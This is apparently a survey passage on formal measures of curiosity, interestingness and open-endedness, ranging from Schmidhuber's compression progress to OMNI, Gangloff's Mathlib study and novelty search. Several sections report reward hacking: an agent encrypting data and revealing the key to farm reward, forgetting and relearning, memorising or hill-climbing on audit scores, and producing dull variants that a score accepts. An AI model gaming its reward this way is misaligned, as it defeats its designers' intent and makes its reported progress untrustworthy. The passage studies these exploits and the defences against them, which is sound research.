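Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) therefore rewards an agent for finding shorter descriptions of what it has observed. His example is Newton's law of gravity. It takes only a short piece of code to write down, but greatly shortens the description of every falling apple on record. The agent stores its entire history, keeps trying to compress it, and receives a reward equal to the number of bits it saves:

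r = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

C is the number of bits needed to describe the history with a given compressor. Ideally, C would be the history's Kolmogorov complexity, but nobody can compute that in general, so a real agent has to use the best compressor it has found.

We can apply this formula to the pattern in the table. Suppose each block has 100 symbols, and the agent recompresses all its stored blocks whenever its model improves. After the first block, the cost falls from 1.0 to 0.6 bits on 100 symbols, which saves 40 bits. The next improvement saves 0.3 bits on each of 200 symbols, or 60 bits, and the one after that saves 0.2 bits on each of 300 symbols, also 60 bits. After that there is nothing to save. Learning progress paid less for each improvement, but compression progress pays more for a later improvement if it explains more past data. (This ignores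 any change in the size of the model.)

Counting the size of the model also prevents a machine from being rewarded for memorising data. If it stores a thousand coin flips and then "predicts" them perfectly, its error falls from 1 bit per flip to 0, but its memory grows by a thousand bits. The total description is no shorter, so the machine gets no reward.

*Driven by Compression Progress* distinguishes interest from beauty. Something is more beautiful to an observer the fewer bits the observer needs to describe it, and its interestingness is the rate at which that number falls. A beautiful thing is therefore interesting only while the observer is still discovering what makes it simple. This fits how people choose music. They don't want to hear a song ten times in a row, but a completely unfamiliar rhythm may sound like noise.

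More recent work treats interestingness as a forecast of compression progress. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) studies when an agent can predict where it will make progress. *Position* (Schmidhuber and Herrmann) defines interestingness as "the expected future compression progress under further engagement". An agent needs this forecast because it has to choose what to study before it knows how much it will learn.

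Schmidhuber would rather program such a drive from the start, because an agent could need an enormous amount of computation to discover curiosity by itself, especially if outside rewards are rare. He accepts that a sufficiently general agent with an outside goal would discover it wherever it was useful, much as Yudkowsky's optimiser calculates the value of information. He also warns that some environments punish curiosity.

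### Encrypting data and revealing the key

Schmidhuber gave a talk about compression progress at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to The New Atlantis (2009), the talk's title presented compression progress as the principle behind curiosity, creativity, art, science, music and humour. Yudkowsky objected during the questions, and repeated his objection in a 2016 talk that his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published as *AI Alignment*. He agreed that science compresses data, but said that an agent could get far more reward by building a device that "encrypts streams of 1s and 0s" and later reveals the key.

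For example, a device could encrypt a million 1s with a 100-bit key. The result looks like a million coin flips, so the agent needs about a million bits to store it. When the device reveals the key, the agent can store the key and a short decoding program instead, which saves nearly a million bits, perhaps more than a scientist would save by discovering a law of nature. The device can then pick a new key and start again.

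The agent would be doing what its reward encourages, so this wouldn't be a malfunction. Yudkowsky argued more broadly that people who invent a goal for an AI tend to imagine it doing things they like, while the AI searches for whatever scores highest.

Steve Rayhawk independently raised nearly the same problem, using a random-number generator instead of a cipher. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks (2010) worked out when the trick succeeds. An agent that had unlimited computing power and cared only about the length of a description could already describe the stream with a short program. The program would try every key until one reproduced the first few hundred bits, then use that key to produce the rest, so revealing the key would barely shorten the description.

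Schmidhuber also proposed a measure that charges for running time:

C = program length + log₂(running time)

Halving the running time then saves one bit. Trying 2¹⁰⁰ keys at about a hundred steps each adds about 107 bits, while decoding the stream with a known key, at about a million steps, adds only 20, so revealing the key would save about 87 bits instead of nearly a million. When the stream is exponentially longer than the key, Looks gets an even smaller saving, about the logarithm of the key's length.

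But these calculations assume that the agent can run a program that tries all the keys, and no real agent could try all 2¹⁰⁰. As Looks points out, Schmidhuber intended compression progress for agents with limited computing power, and the trick works on such agents.

Schmidhuber's theory allows another reply, because it requires comparing the old and new compressors on the same history, which now includes the key. If the old compressor could already use a key that appeared later in the history, it would shorten the stream just as much as the new one, and the reward would be zero. The agent would then be rewarded only once, when it learned how to decode such streams. But this works only if the key counts as data. If the agent stores each key in its compressor, every new key counts as an improvement. The agent could also invent a new cipher each time, so that the old compressor could never decode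 the stream.

*Looks* suggests weighting data so that saving bits earns a reward on faces or books but not on encrypted streams. This would block the trick, but somebody would have to choose the weights, and compression progress was attractive partly because it seemed to make that choice unnecessary.

Looks also doubts that people simply maximise compression progress. People value a reward t steps away at roughly 1/(1 + t) of its immediate value, which makes them take quick rewards even when doing so spoils better ones. He thinks they therefore prefer art that controls how fast they can discover its patterns, even if they discover less in total.

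### Measuring progress on a sealed test

The encryption trick works because the agent influences the data that determine its reward. Mittal and Gupta's proposal is to measure progress on a "sealed audit", a fixed set of test data that the agent can't choose, change or inspect. If E(θ) is the average error on the audit of a model in state θ, the reward at step t is

rₜ = E(θₜ₋₁) − E(θₜ)

When we add up the rewards, every error except the first and last cancels out:

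r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T = E(θ₀) − E(θ_T)

The total reward therefore equals the agent's total improvement at predicting the audit data from start to finish, whatever it does in between. Mittal and Gupta proved this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. An agent that built an encryption device would earn no reward from it unless decoding the streams also helped it predict the audit data. Noise can't provide unlimited reward either. If the audit includes fair coin flips, the error on them can't fall below 1 bit per flip, so the agent can earn at most the extra error it starts with from misjudging the coin.

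The reward has to be negative when the model gets worse. Otherwise, an agent could forget the pattern in the table and relearn it, earning up to 0.9 bits per symbol each time. When Mittal and Gupta ignored the negative rewards in one experiment, a model that repeatedly forgot and relearned collected a total reward of 1.42, although it ended up slightly worse than it started. One of Schmidhuber's 1991 designs used the absolute value of the expected change in the model, so it could in principle have rewarded forgetting too.

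Another experiment measured progress on data the agent had selected itself, which made its improvement look about forty times larger than it was. The agent appeared to improve by 29 to 30, but it improved by only about 0.7 on the audit.

A real audit has a limited number of test items, so its results depend partly on chance. Suppose the measured error is always within Δ of the true error, for any model the agent could reach. The total reward can then exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, because the measurement can be off by Δ at both the start and the end. This limit doesn't grow with the number of steps. In the experiments, making the audit four times larger roughly halved Δ.

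The limit is useless if the model can memorise the audit. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on an audit of 24 items, it appeared to improve by 2.39 but got worse by 1.50 on fresh data. Even an agent that sees only its scores can exploit them by trying many small changes and keeping those that score well. With 200 test items and 8,000 tries, this produced an overstatement of 3.24, about twice the allowed 1.64, in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores or releasing a score only once reduced the overstatement to zero. The attack also failed on audits of 3,200 items or more.

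In the experiment with noisy puzzles, training with the sealed-audit reward gave an accuracy of 38.7%, compared with 37.6% for choosing puzzles at random and 39.1% for training only on learnable puzzles. This was slightly better than the other curiosity rewards. Noise made up 22% of its training, compared with 18% for the intrinsic curiosity module, so its advantage probably came from a better selection of learnable puzzles.

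A sealed audit also limits how long the agent stays curious. The error can't fall below some minimum, so the total reward is finite. Once the model has learned everything it can about the audit data, further discoveries earn no reward. The people who choose these data therefore decide in advance what the agent is rewarded for learning, and Mittal and Gupta caution that the data may not cover everything people care about.

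Schmidhuber's formula has no such limit, because the agent's history keeps growing and there can always be more to compress. But the agent helps decide what goes into that history, so it can fill the history with encrypted streams. Engineers could instead replace the audit whenever the agent had learned it. This would give the agent new things to learn, but the engineers would need a way to choose audits worth learning.

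## What counts as interesting

A program that chose its own audits would have to decide which of the things it could learn are worth learning. Learning progress alone isn't a sufficient guide. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new patterns. Each pattern takes a little learning, so the agent could carry on indefinitely without doing anything a person would call interesting.

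There is no agreed definition of "interesting". Guerzhoy discusses the same problem with "creative" in *Why a Formal Definition of Computational Creativity Might be Elusive*, and treats it as a family-resemblance concept, Wittgenstein's term for concepts like "game", whose examples resemble each other in various ways but have no single feature in common. There may be several barely related ways for a program to be creative, and its past experience matters as well as its output. Guerzhoy compares creative programs to SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true. Good SAT solvers exist, but there is no theory of what makes them good, partly because each suits only some kinds of formula. Guerzhoy concludes only that a formal definition might be out of reach.

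People also disagree about what is interesting. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, contrasts the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who prized mathematics for having no use, with the physicist Eugene Wigner, who marvelled at how useful it is. A formula for interestingness can still be useful to an exploring program despite this disagreement, but its scores must match people's judgements in most cases, and must still do so once the program starts searching for high scores.

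### Novelty and surprise

The simplest candidate is novelty, the distance between a thing and the most similar thing that came before it. Gangloff measures the novelty of a theorem x by using a language model to turn each statement into a list of numbers, v, and computing

novelty(x) = 1 − max cos(v(x), v(y))

where y ranges over earlier results. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so an exact copy has a novelty of 0. A theorem about objects that nobody has studied before scores much higher.

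A routine generalisation of a known theorem is new but may be dull. Almost every long record of coin flips is also new, and even less interesting. However, a reformulation that adds no new facts can be very valuable if it shortens many proofs.

Mondol and Brown (2021), in *Computational Creativity and Aesthetics with Algorithmic Information Theory*, try to measure novelty after removing whatever a work has in common with earlier ones. Suppose a program paints children in a playground, and needs only a list of their positions, d, to produce each painting. If d₁ to dₙ are the positions in earlier paintings, the novelty of the new one is

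K(d | d₁, …, dₙ) − K(d)

where K(d) is the Kolmogorov complexity of d, and K(d | d₁, …, dₙ) is the length of the shortest program that produces d when it can consult the earlier positions. The score is negative if the earlier positions help, and reaches its maximum of about 0 if they don't. Children playing a game for the first time could score near 0. Unfortunately, so would children scattered at random, because one random scatter says nothing about the next.

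Surprise has a similar problem. The usual measure is surprisal, another name for the prediction error log₂(1/p). Mondol and Brown imagine someone who has read thousands of pages typed by a monkey, and then sees it type the first page of *Hamlet*. If the reader expects random typing on 29 keys, every page of 1,000 characters has the same probability, and so the same surprisal of about 4,860 bits. If the reader expects English, the gibberish has a higher surprisal than *Hamlet*. The reader would be astonished by *Hamlet* because it has a far better explanation than random typing, and surprisal doesn't measure how good an explanation is.

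### Logical depth

In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett calls an object logically deep if the short programs that produce it take many steps to run. He treats these programs as the object's most plausible explanations, and the number of steps as the length of its plausible history. A fossil is deep because it is very unlikely to exist except as the result of a long evolution.

Mondol and Brown use this form of the definition:

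depthₛ(x) = min{time(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + s}

The depth of x is the running time of the fastest program that makes the computer U print x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program. The allowance s matters because the shortest program might be very slow while another program, one bit longer, is fast.

Bennett's own version uses programs generated by coin flips. Let P(x) be the probability that such a program prints x and halts, and Pₜ(x) the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence if

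Pₜ(x) / P(x) < 2⁻ᵇ

For b = 10, this means that programs finishing within t steps account for less than a thousandth of the total probability of x.

Depth matches our sense of what is interesting in cases where Kolmogorov complexity doesn't. A million zeros are shallow, because a short loop prints them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow, because their shortest program does little more than copy them out. The second million digits of π may be deep, because the known short programs for them take a long time, but nobody has ruled out a short, fast one.

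Bennett also proved that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one (the "slow growth law"). If it could, we could combine the process with a short, fast program for the shallow object to get a short, fast program for the deep one, but a deep object has no such program.

But deep things can be boring. Bennett found the pull-tab of a beer can outside his hotel, and argued that it was nearly as deep as the civilisation that produced the beer, because it is so unlikely to exist without one. He also described an algorithm that is certain to produce a deep string. It simulates every computation of fewer than 2ᴺ steps, then prints the first string of N bits that those computations are very unlikely to produce. This string has a long history, but all we can learn from it is that fast programs rarely print it. Mondol (2021), in *On the Computational Complexity of Determining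 Value*, adds that even a string of zeros is deep if its length is a deep number.

*A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) points out that depth is also too low for some highly organised objects, because their organisation takes a long description rather than a long computation.

### Short programs that are all slow

Mondol and Brown propose logical depth as a measure of the value of creative work. Ventura and Brown, in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, summarise the idea in three cases. An object is trivial if a short, fast program produces it. It is random if no short program produces it but a long one can do so quickly. It is interesting if short programs produce it, but all of them are slow.

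An algebra book is a good example of something interesting. All its theorems follow from a few definitions and axioms, so a short program could in principle derive them, but only by doing an enormous amount of work. The book is valuable because it saves readers from repeating that work. A record of coin flips contains more information, but it doesn't save readers any work.

The word "all" is there to prevent fraud. Mondol and Brown imagine a painter who puts dots on a canvas at random, claims that they depict his relationships, and supplies a short program that slowly simulates his life before printing the dots. If a fast program of about the same length also prints them, the slow one is no evidence that the dots have value, because its extra steps may be padding.

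Even so, worthless near-copies of a deep work also count as deep. If an algebra book is deep, so is the same book with one word changed. Ventura and Brown therefore want a creative program to check for novelty as well as depth, so that it can't keep producing near-copies of its best work.

The definition also fails for short works. A haiku of 60 characters takes 480 bits, and a program that contains the haiku and prints it is only slightly longer and finishes almost immediately. According to Bennett, depth becomes reasonably robust only for objects longer than a few thousand bits. Brown and Mondol (2021), in *On the Problem of Small Objects*, acknowledge that poems, headlines and song lyrics can't be deep in the usual sense. They suggest restricting which programs count, so that depth can distinguish good short works from ordinary ones.

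Finally, the definition ignores culture and the observer, as Mondol and Brown admit. John Cage's *4′33″*, in which the performers play nothing, takes a line to describe and almost no time to compute, yet Mondol and Brown call it one of the most influential classical pieces of the twentieth century.

### Applying a measure that nobody can compute

A language model is enough to compute surprisal and Gangloff's version of novelty, but the results depend on the model. Mondol and Brown's measures, including logical depth, are as uncomputable as Kolmogorov complexity.

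In a blog post, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett explains that one can prove that an object is deep, given exponential effort, but can't prove that it is shallow, because a short program that is still running might yet print it. A program that judged objects by their depth could therefore confirm some good finds, but it could never be sure that an object was dull enough to throw away.

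Confirming a good find is also impractically slow. Suppose the painter claims that his 100-bit program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to print a 1,000-bit picture, and that no program of 100 bits or fewer prints it faster. Mondol's method is to run every program of 100 bits or fewer for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which takes more than 10³³⁰ steps in total.

Practical systems need a measurable stand-in for interestingness. *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity* (2010) uses the time it takes to decompress a compressed image. Plain images and random noise decompress quickly, while complex images that aren't random take longer. But this method can detect only the kinds of pattern that the compression software is designed to find.

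### Asking a language model

Zhang and colleagues built OMNI, a system that uses a language model to help choose what an agent practises. People can often recognise something interesting without being able to define it, and they write a lot about what interests and bores them. A language model trained on this writing may have learned to make similar judgements.

OMNI first looks for tasks on which the agent's success rate has recently been changing, a form of learning progress. It then gives the language model a list of tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the remaining tasks people would find interesting to learn next. If the model rates a task as boring, OMNI multiplies the chance of practising it by 0.001.

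The researchers tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*, using GPT-3. They chose 15 tasks from the game as interesting, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, such as collecting two pieces of wood, or three, and 1,023 tasks that the agent was bound to fail. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

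After 100 million steps, agents that practised tasks at random had typically learned 3 of the 15 interesting tasks. Agents guided only by learning progress had learned 9, and agents guided by OMNI had learned 14. Counting the boring tasks too, the OMNI agents had learned 82, compared with 55 for learning progress alone. Replacing GPT-3's judgements with the researchers' own labels made almost no difference.

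This shows that a language model can detect repetition, and that skipping repetition helps an agent learn. In further tests, GPT-3 also handled boring tasks that combined two interesting ones or renamed them. These results are much weaker evidence that the model can identify what is worth learning, because the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting and built the boring ones from them.

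A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), no longer needs a list of tasks. Language models propose a task in words, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments, then write the code for the simulated world and the reward. The system compares the task with the most similar ones in an archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. Otherwise, an agent trains on it, and the task joins the archive whether or not the agent succeeds, so that later proposals can build on successes and avoid what is still too hard.

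In principle OMNI-EPIC could produce any task a computer can simulate, but the experiments used one physics simulator and a simple robot with six possible actions. In Crafter, the researchers could compare GPT-3's judgements with their labels. OMNI-EPIC has no such labels, and language models both propose and approve the tasks, so a blind spot they share could go unnoticed.

Other systems use language models to judge research ideas and mathematical conjectures. The evidence on how well these judgements match people's is mixed. Gangloff cites a 2025 study by Mishra and colleagues in which language models didn't reliably match people's views of which mathematics problems were interesting. In a 2024 study by Gu and Krenn, GPT-4o predicted which research ideas experts would find interesting about as well as a model trained on the experts' own ratings.

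Ventura and Brown make a more basic objection, that language models learn to imitate their training data and will therefore never produce anything creative. This looks too strong now that, as Gangloff notes, an OpenAI model has disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. But Erdős had chosen the question. Gangloff thinks models have been less successful at deciding which questions and definitions are worth having, and that is where a sense of what is interesting matters most.

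### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff tested formulas and language models against choices that mathematicians had already made. The main source was Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean, from which Gangloff took 237,115 theorems. Some of these theorems had been singled out in one of three ways: the people who write a file mark its main results, curators put theorems on lists such as "100 theorems", and the community gives some theorems names. The three sets of theorems overlap little.

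For each theorem, Gangloff computed 15 features that are available as soon as the theorem is proved. Some describe the statement, such as its length, number of hypotheses, novelty and surprisal to a language model. Others describe the proof, such as its length relative to the statement, the number of subfields it draws on, and its dependency height (the length of the longest chain of earlier results beneath it). Gangloff then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find the feature weights that best predicted each kind of choice, and always tested the weights on files not used to fit them.

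The measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen theorem that mathematicians singled out above one from the same subfield that they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| What ranks the theorems | Marked as a main result | On a curated list | Given a name |
|---|---|---|---|
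| Proof length ÷ statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Dependency height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use in other proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All 15 features and the judge | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature did as well as the whole profile. Novelty alone was close to guessing, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.57. Surprisal tended to rank items in the wrong order for two of the three practices. In about 70% of pairs, a general language model assigned lower surprisal to the theorem on a curated list than to the one that wasn't. The model wasn't given the theorems' names, but famous statements may still have been familiar to it.

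Information about later use added almost nothing to the 15 features. This helps an exploring program, which has to decide which discoveries to keep before anyone has used them.

The judge in the table was Qwen2.5-32B, which rated each theorem from 0 (a routine lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark). On a subset of about 24,000 theorems where it also saw the proofs, it did about as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and better on curated lists (0.820 against 0.775). Gangloff thinks this is because the model has learned which results people teach and survey, and no measurement of a proof can reveal that. Qwen2.5-32B dates from 2024, so a stronger recent model might do better.

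Gangloff then asked how much the three practices have in common, by fitting one set of weights to all of them together. For main results, the shared weights gave an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.783 for weights that were also adjusted to that practice. Since guessing gives 0.5, the shared weights keep

(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 91%

of the signal. The figure is 99% for curated lists and 98% for names. The shared weights favour theorems with explicit hypotheses and with proofs that are long for their statements, rest on many layers of earlier results and draw on several subfields.

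Giving each subfield its own weights made the predictions slightly worse, which suggests that algebraists and probabilists value similar things. Individual authors do differ slightly in taste. Gangloff split each of 500 prolific authors' papers into two halves and used each half to estimate the author's deviation from the shared weights. The two estimates agreed four to six times more closely than estimates from random sets of papers in the same field.

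### Other libraries and later years

Agreement within Mathlib could reflect the habits of one community, so Gangloff applied its shared weights to two other libraries, Metamath and HOL Light, using the five features common to all three. The shared weights predicted which Metamath theorems were on the "100 theorems" list almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778). They were better than weights fitted to HOL Light at predicting which HOL Light theorems were named after a person (0.749 against 0.715).

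They did worse than guessing on Metamath results with other kinds of names, with an AUROC of 0.416. Most of these results are elementary laws, such as the commutative law. People name them because they use them all the time, so a name isn't always a sign that a result is interesting.

Gangloff also tried to predict which results in 20,144 ordinary papers appeared in the introduction. Features of the statement predicted this barely better than guessing (0.529), while features of the proof reached 0.626 and the judge reached 0.669. Ordinary papers were harder partly because informal proofs leave out many of the results they depend on. The comparison is also stricter, because even the theorems left out of the introduction were chosen for the paper.

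A model may simply recognise well-known theorems, which could explain some of this success. To check, Gangloff took Mathlib's curated lists as they stood at four dates in 2024 and 2025 and tried to predict what people added later. The features predicted these additions with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85, and the judge with 0.85 to 0.89. But most of the additions were classical results that had been famous for years, so this mainly tests whether a program can predict what curators will add.

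A better test used papers posted from November 2025 to August 2026, after the language models were released. The judge did slightly better on these than on older papers (0.702 against 0.674), so its score didn't depend on memory of the papers. Predicting which results later papers would cite was harder, with the features scoring 0.569 and the judge 0.591. A prediction based only on whether a result was in the introduction and whether it was called a theorem or a lemma scored higher, at 0.625.

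The results for definitions differed from those for theorems. Features available at the start only weakly predicted which definitions mathematicians would mark as important (AUROC 0.609), and the judge did worse (0.549). Later use was the best predictor (0.677). A definition seems to matter because of what it makes possible, which nobody can tell from the definition alone.

These results make it hard to argue that interestingness is just a matter of personal taste, at least in pure mathematics, but they don't show that the chosen theorems deserve the attention. Mathematicians learn from similar textbooks and may have picked up the same habits, and a theorem can become well known because its author is famous or it's easy to teach. Gangloff calls the result "interestingness as practised". It leaves out applied mathematicians and scientists who use mathematics, and there is little reason to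 expect the same weights to work for biology or music, where most work has no formal proof to measure.

### When an agent optimises the score

All of Gangloff's tests rank theorems that people wrote for their own reasons. An exploring agent would generate its own theorems, and almost all of them might be dull. Suppose it generates a million, of which 1,000 are interesting. A test that accepts 90% of the interesting theorems and 5% of the rest would have an AUROC of at least 0.925, higher than any in the table. But it would accept 900 interesting theorems and 49,950 dull ones, so fewer than 2% of the accepted theorems would be interesting.

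If the agent also learns from its scores, it will look for the kinds of dull theorem that the test accepts. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Zhang and colleagues describe agents that satisfy a novelty measure by producing many trivial solutions that differ only superficially. An agent rewarded for long proofs of short statements could prove the value of the millionth digit of π, then the next, and so on. With enough computing power, an agent rewarded for depth could run Bennett's algorithm and print strings that nobody wants to read.

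Zhang and colleagues use this problem to argue for a language model instead of a formula. But a language model's rating is also a score, and an agent could learn which descriptions the model overrates. OMNI mostly avoids this because it rewards its agents for completing tasks, not for getting high ratings from the model. OMNI-EPIC doesn't train its task generator to get high ratings either. The results of both papers therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if an agent did try to maximise the model's ratings.

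The closest evidence comes from another of Gangloff's experiments. A language model took 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out and wrote variants of them, including special cases, weaker versions and generalisations. A prover confirmed that the variants were true. The task was to pick the original from a group of typically six statements. Random choice succeeded 21% of the time, the judge 34%, and the features 33%. The features' success rate rose to 55% when they included how predictable the statement was from the text before it in the file. But mathematicians had written that text to lead up to the original, so an agent with a new theorem would have no such clue.

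Even the 33% was misleading. Gangloff removed the features that directly revealed how a variant was made, then refitted the weights without one kind of variant at a time and tested them on that kind. Against weaker versions and generalisations, the weights were only slightly better than guessing. Against special cases, they ranked the original higher in only 16% of pairs. An agent that used those weights as its reward could raise its score by generating special cases of a good theorem.

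Gangloff suggests that an agent could choose between variants by comparing what each one lets it prove, and could keep a new definition for a while to see whether it is useful. Both tests are harder to fake than a rating of the statement, but the agent would have to spend time on many ideas before knowing whether they were interesting.

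## Search without a fixed goal

An agent can exploit any fixed score for interestingness, so some researchers build programs that search without one. They want these programs to be open-ended, meaning that the programs keep producing things that an observer finds new and can still learn from.

An open-ended program keeps finding new and surprising things to do. A very large search space doesn't guarantee this, because a program can have billions of options and still run out of new things to do. Endless output doesn't guarantee it either, since a program that counts upwards forever never surprises anyone. A program can also improve steadily on one score without being open-ended. For example, a sorting program could get slightly faster every year and still only sort.

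Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give a formal definition. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as papers, pictures or game strategies. An observer who has seen the first t of them tries to predict a later one, number T, and ℓ(t, T) is the error of that prediction. The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a still later artifact T′ with

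E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

where E is an average over chance. It is learnable if, for every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable. It is novel if an observer who stopped learning now would always face something harder to predict later. It is learnable if an observer who keeps learning gets better at predicting everything still to come.

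Suppose a reader who has finished t chapters of an endless textbook has an error of T − t on chapter T. After two chapters, the error is 8 for chapter 10 and 18 for chapter 20, so the book is novel because later chapters have larger errors. After eight chapters, the error for chapter 10 has fallen to 2, so the book is also learnable because reading more reduces the error on a given chapter.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them, but for a student of engineering the system is open-ended. The observer also chooses how to measure prediction error, which determines what counts as interesting. For example, a student reading research papers cares about predicting their methods but not their fonts.

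### Testing the definition

A random-number generator is not open-ended because its later outputs, like flips of a fair coin, are no harder to predict than its earlier ones, and seeing more of them doesn't improve predictions. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels isn't open-ended either. It may always show something new, but the old channels don't help anyone predict the next one.

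With a small change, the random-number generator meets the definition. Suppose a program prints the first coin flip, then the first two flips, then the first three, and so on. After t of these records the observer knows t flips, which leaves an error of T − t bits on record T. This is the same formula as for the textbook, so the program is novel and learnable, although its output would interest nobody. Hughes and colleagues could reply that a sensible observer would choose an error measure that ignores the flips. But then the observer has to decide what is interesting first, and the definition can only be used to check whether interesting things keep appearing.

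Hughes and colleagues use AlphaGo, which became superhuman at Go, as their example of a program that plays itself, but the same reasoning applies to chess. The artifacts are the versions of the program at successive points in its training. Later versions make moves that experts wouldn't expect, and experts can improve by studying them. This can't go on forever, because chess has a finite number of positions and therefore a best possible strategy. An observer who knew that strategy would never see anything new, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn from the games. Such a program is open-ended only for some observers and for a limited time. Still, it can be open-ended for a while even though its only goal is to win, because its opponent keeps improving.

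Biological evolution fits part of this definition. Nobody who had seen only bacteria could have predicted a giraffe, and knowing about earlier animals helps a zoologist predict later ones. But the definition also requires every additional artifact to improve the prediction of every later one, and seeing a new species of beetle probably doesn't help anyone predict whales. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version that allows some exceptions, and evolution would qualify only under a version at least that loose.

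Human science is an informal example of an open-ended process. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers makes the later ones easier to predict. Memory limits how far this can go, because someone who reads harder and harder Wikipedia articles will eventually forget what a derivative is, and then won't be able to follow an article about the chain rule. Science can stay open-ended for people only if they keep compressing what they know into something they can remember.

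Hughes and colleagues argued that the language models of 2024 were not open-ended, because they learned from fixed data, and an observer who had fully modelled that data would find nothing new in their output. They acknowledged that this argument is weaker if developers keep retraining a model on its own interactions, or if the model recombines ideas and checks them against an outside test.

### Two definitions from 2026

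Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system can be novel and learnable without getting better at anything. Their own definition counts only information that an agent needs in order to earn more reward. It applies to problems like the choice between levers, where θ stands for the unknown facts about the payoffs and A for the agent's choice. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level ρ is

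B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among choices with an expected reward of at least ρ

where I(θ; A), the mutual information, is the number of bits that the choice depends on the facts for. If one of eight levers pays 1 and the others pay nothing, always pulling the right one takes 3 bits of information, so B(1) = 3. Pulling at random earns 1/8 and takes none.

Zhu and Van Roy call an environment open-ended if some agent can make its average bit-equivalent over the first T steps grow at least in proportion to T. They proved that several standard problems are not open-ended. With a finite number of levers, the bit-equivalent can't exceed the number of bits needed to identify one lever. With infinitely many levers whose payoffs are independent, it grows no faster than log₂ T, which is only about 20 bits after a million pulls. The infinite case includes the earlier example of an agent that stops exploring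 despite having endless untried options.

Unlimited reward doesn't ensure continued learning either. If an agent could name any whole number and receive that many points, its score could rise forever without it learning anything.

The "insatiable" bandit, an example of an open-ended environment, works like an endless row of switches. Each switch has a hidden value, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. At each step, the agent turns on as many switches as it likes and receives the sum of their values, plus some noise. Turning on an unknown switch loses 1 point on average. But about 16% of the switches have positive values, and the agent can leave a switch off once it knows the value is negative, so a known switch is worth about 0.08 points on average. The agent can always gain more reward, but only by learning about more switches.

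An agent that considers all the switches at once fails, because infinitely many of them look promising. An agent that considers only the first M switches can never use more than M bits. Zhu and Van Roy proved that an agent succeeds if it gradually considers more switches. A version in which every reward is 0 or 1 is also open-ended.

This result supports Tyler's side of the argument about boredom, because it shows that an agent with a single fixed goal can have a reason to keep learning forever if its world is rich enough. But the agent only ever learns whether another switch is good or bad, which a person would soon find dull. The definition also doesn't yet cover environments that change in response to the agent's actions.

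Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, start instead from a finite set P of building blocks, such as comparing two things or retrieving a memory, and a set C of rules for combining them. The closure L(P, C) is everything an agent can make by applying the rules repeatedly. Open-endedness requires an infinite closure, but that is easy to get, since zero and the rule "add one" generate all the natural numbers. Momennejad and Raileanu therefore look for the smallest set of blocks and rules whose closure covers the relevant tasks, which someone still has to choose. On this account, a discovery is interesting if it lets the agent build new kinds of things.

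### Rewarding difference

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe novelty search, which rewards a program only for behaving differently from earlier ones. They tested it on a simulated robot in a maze. The method starts with a population of small neural networks, each of which controls the robot for one run. It records where each run ends and computes

novelty(x) = [dist(x, y₁) + … + dist(x, yₖ)] / k

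where y₁ to yₖ are the k most similar endings, taken from the current population and from an archive of endings that were unusual in their time. The networks with the highest scores reproduce with small random changes, which can include extra neurons and connections. Sufficiently novel endings join the archive, and the cycle repeats. Ending up in a familiar corner earns little, so the search moves on. The score contains no information about where the goal is. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only in order to know when to stop.

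Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with the usual method, which rewards robots for finishing close to the goal. Their harder maze had dead ends near the goal, so a robot had to move away from the goal to get round them. Rewarding closeness solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, choosing parents at random solved it in 4, and novelty search solved it in 39. In a simulation of a two-legged robot, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 for walkers selected for distance.

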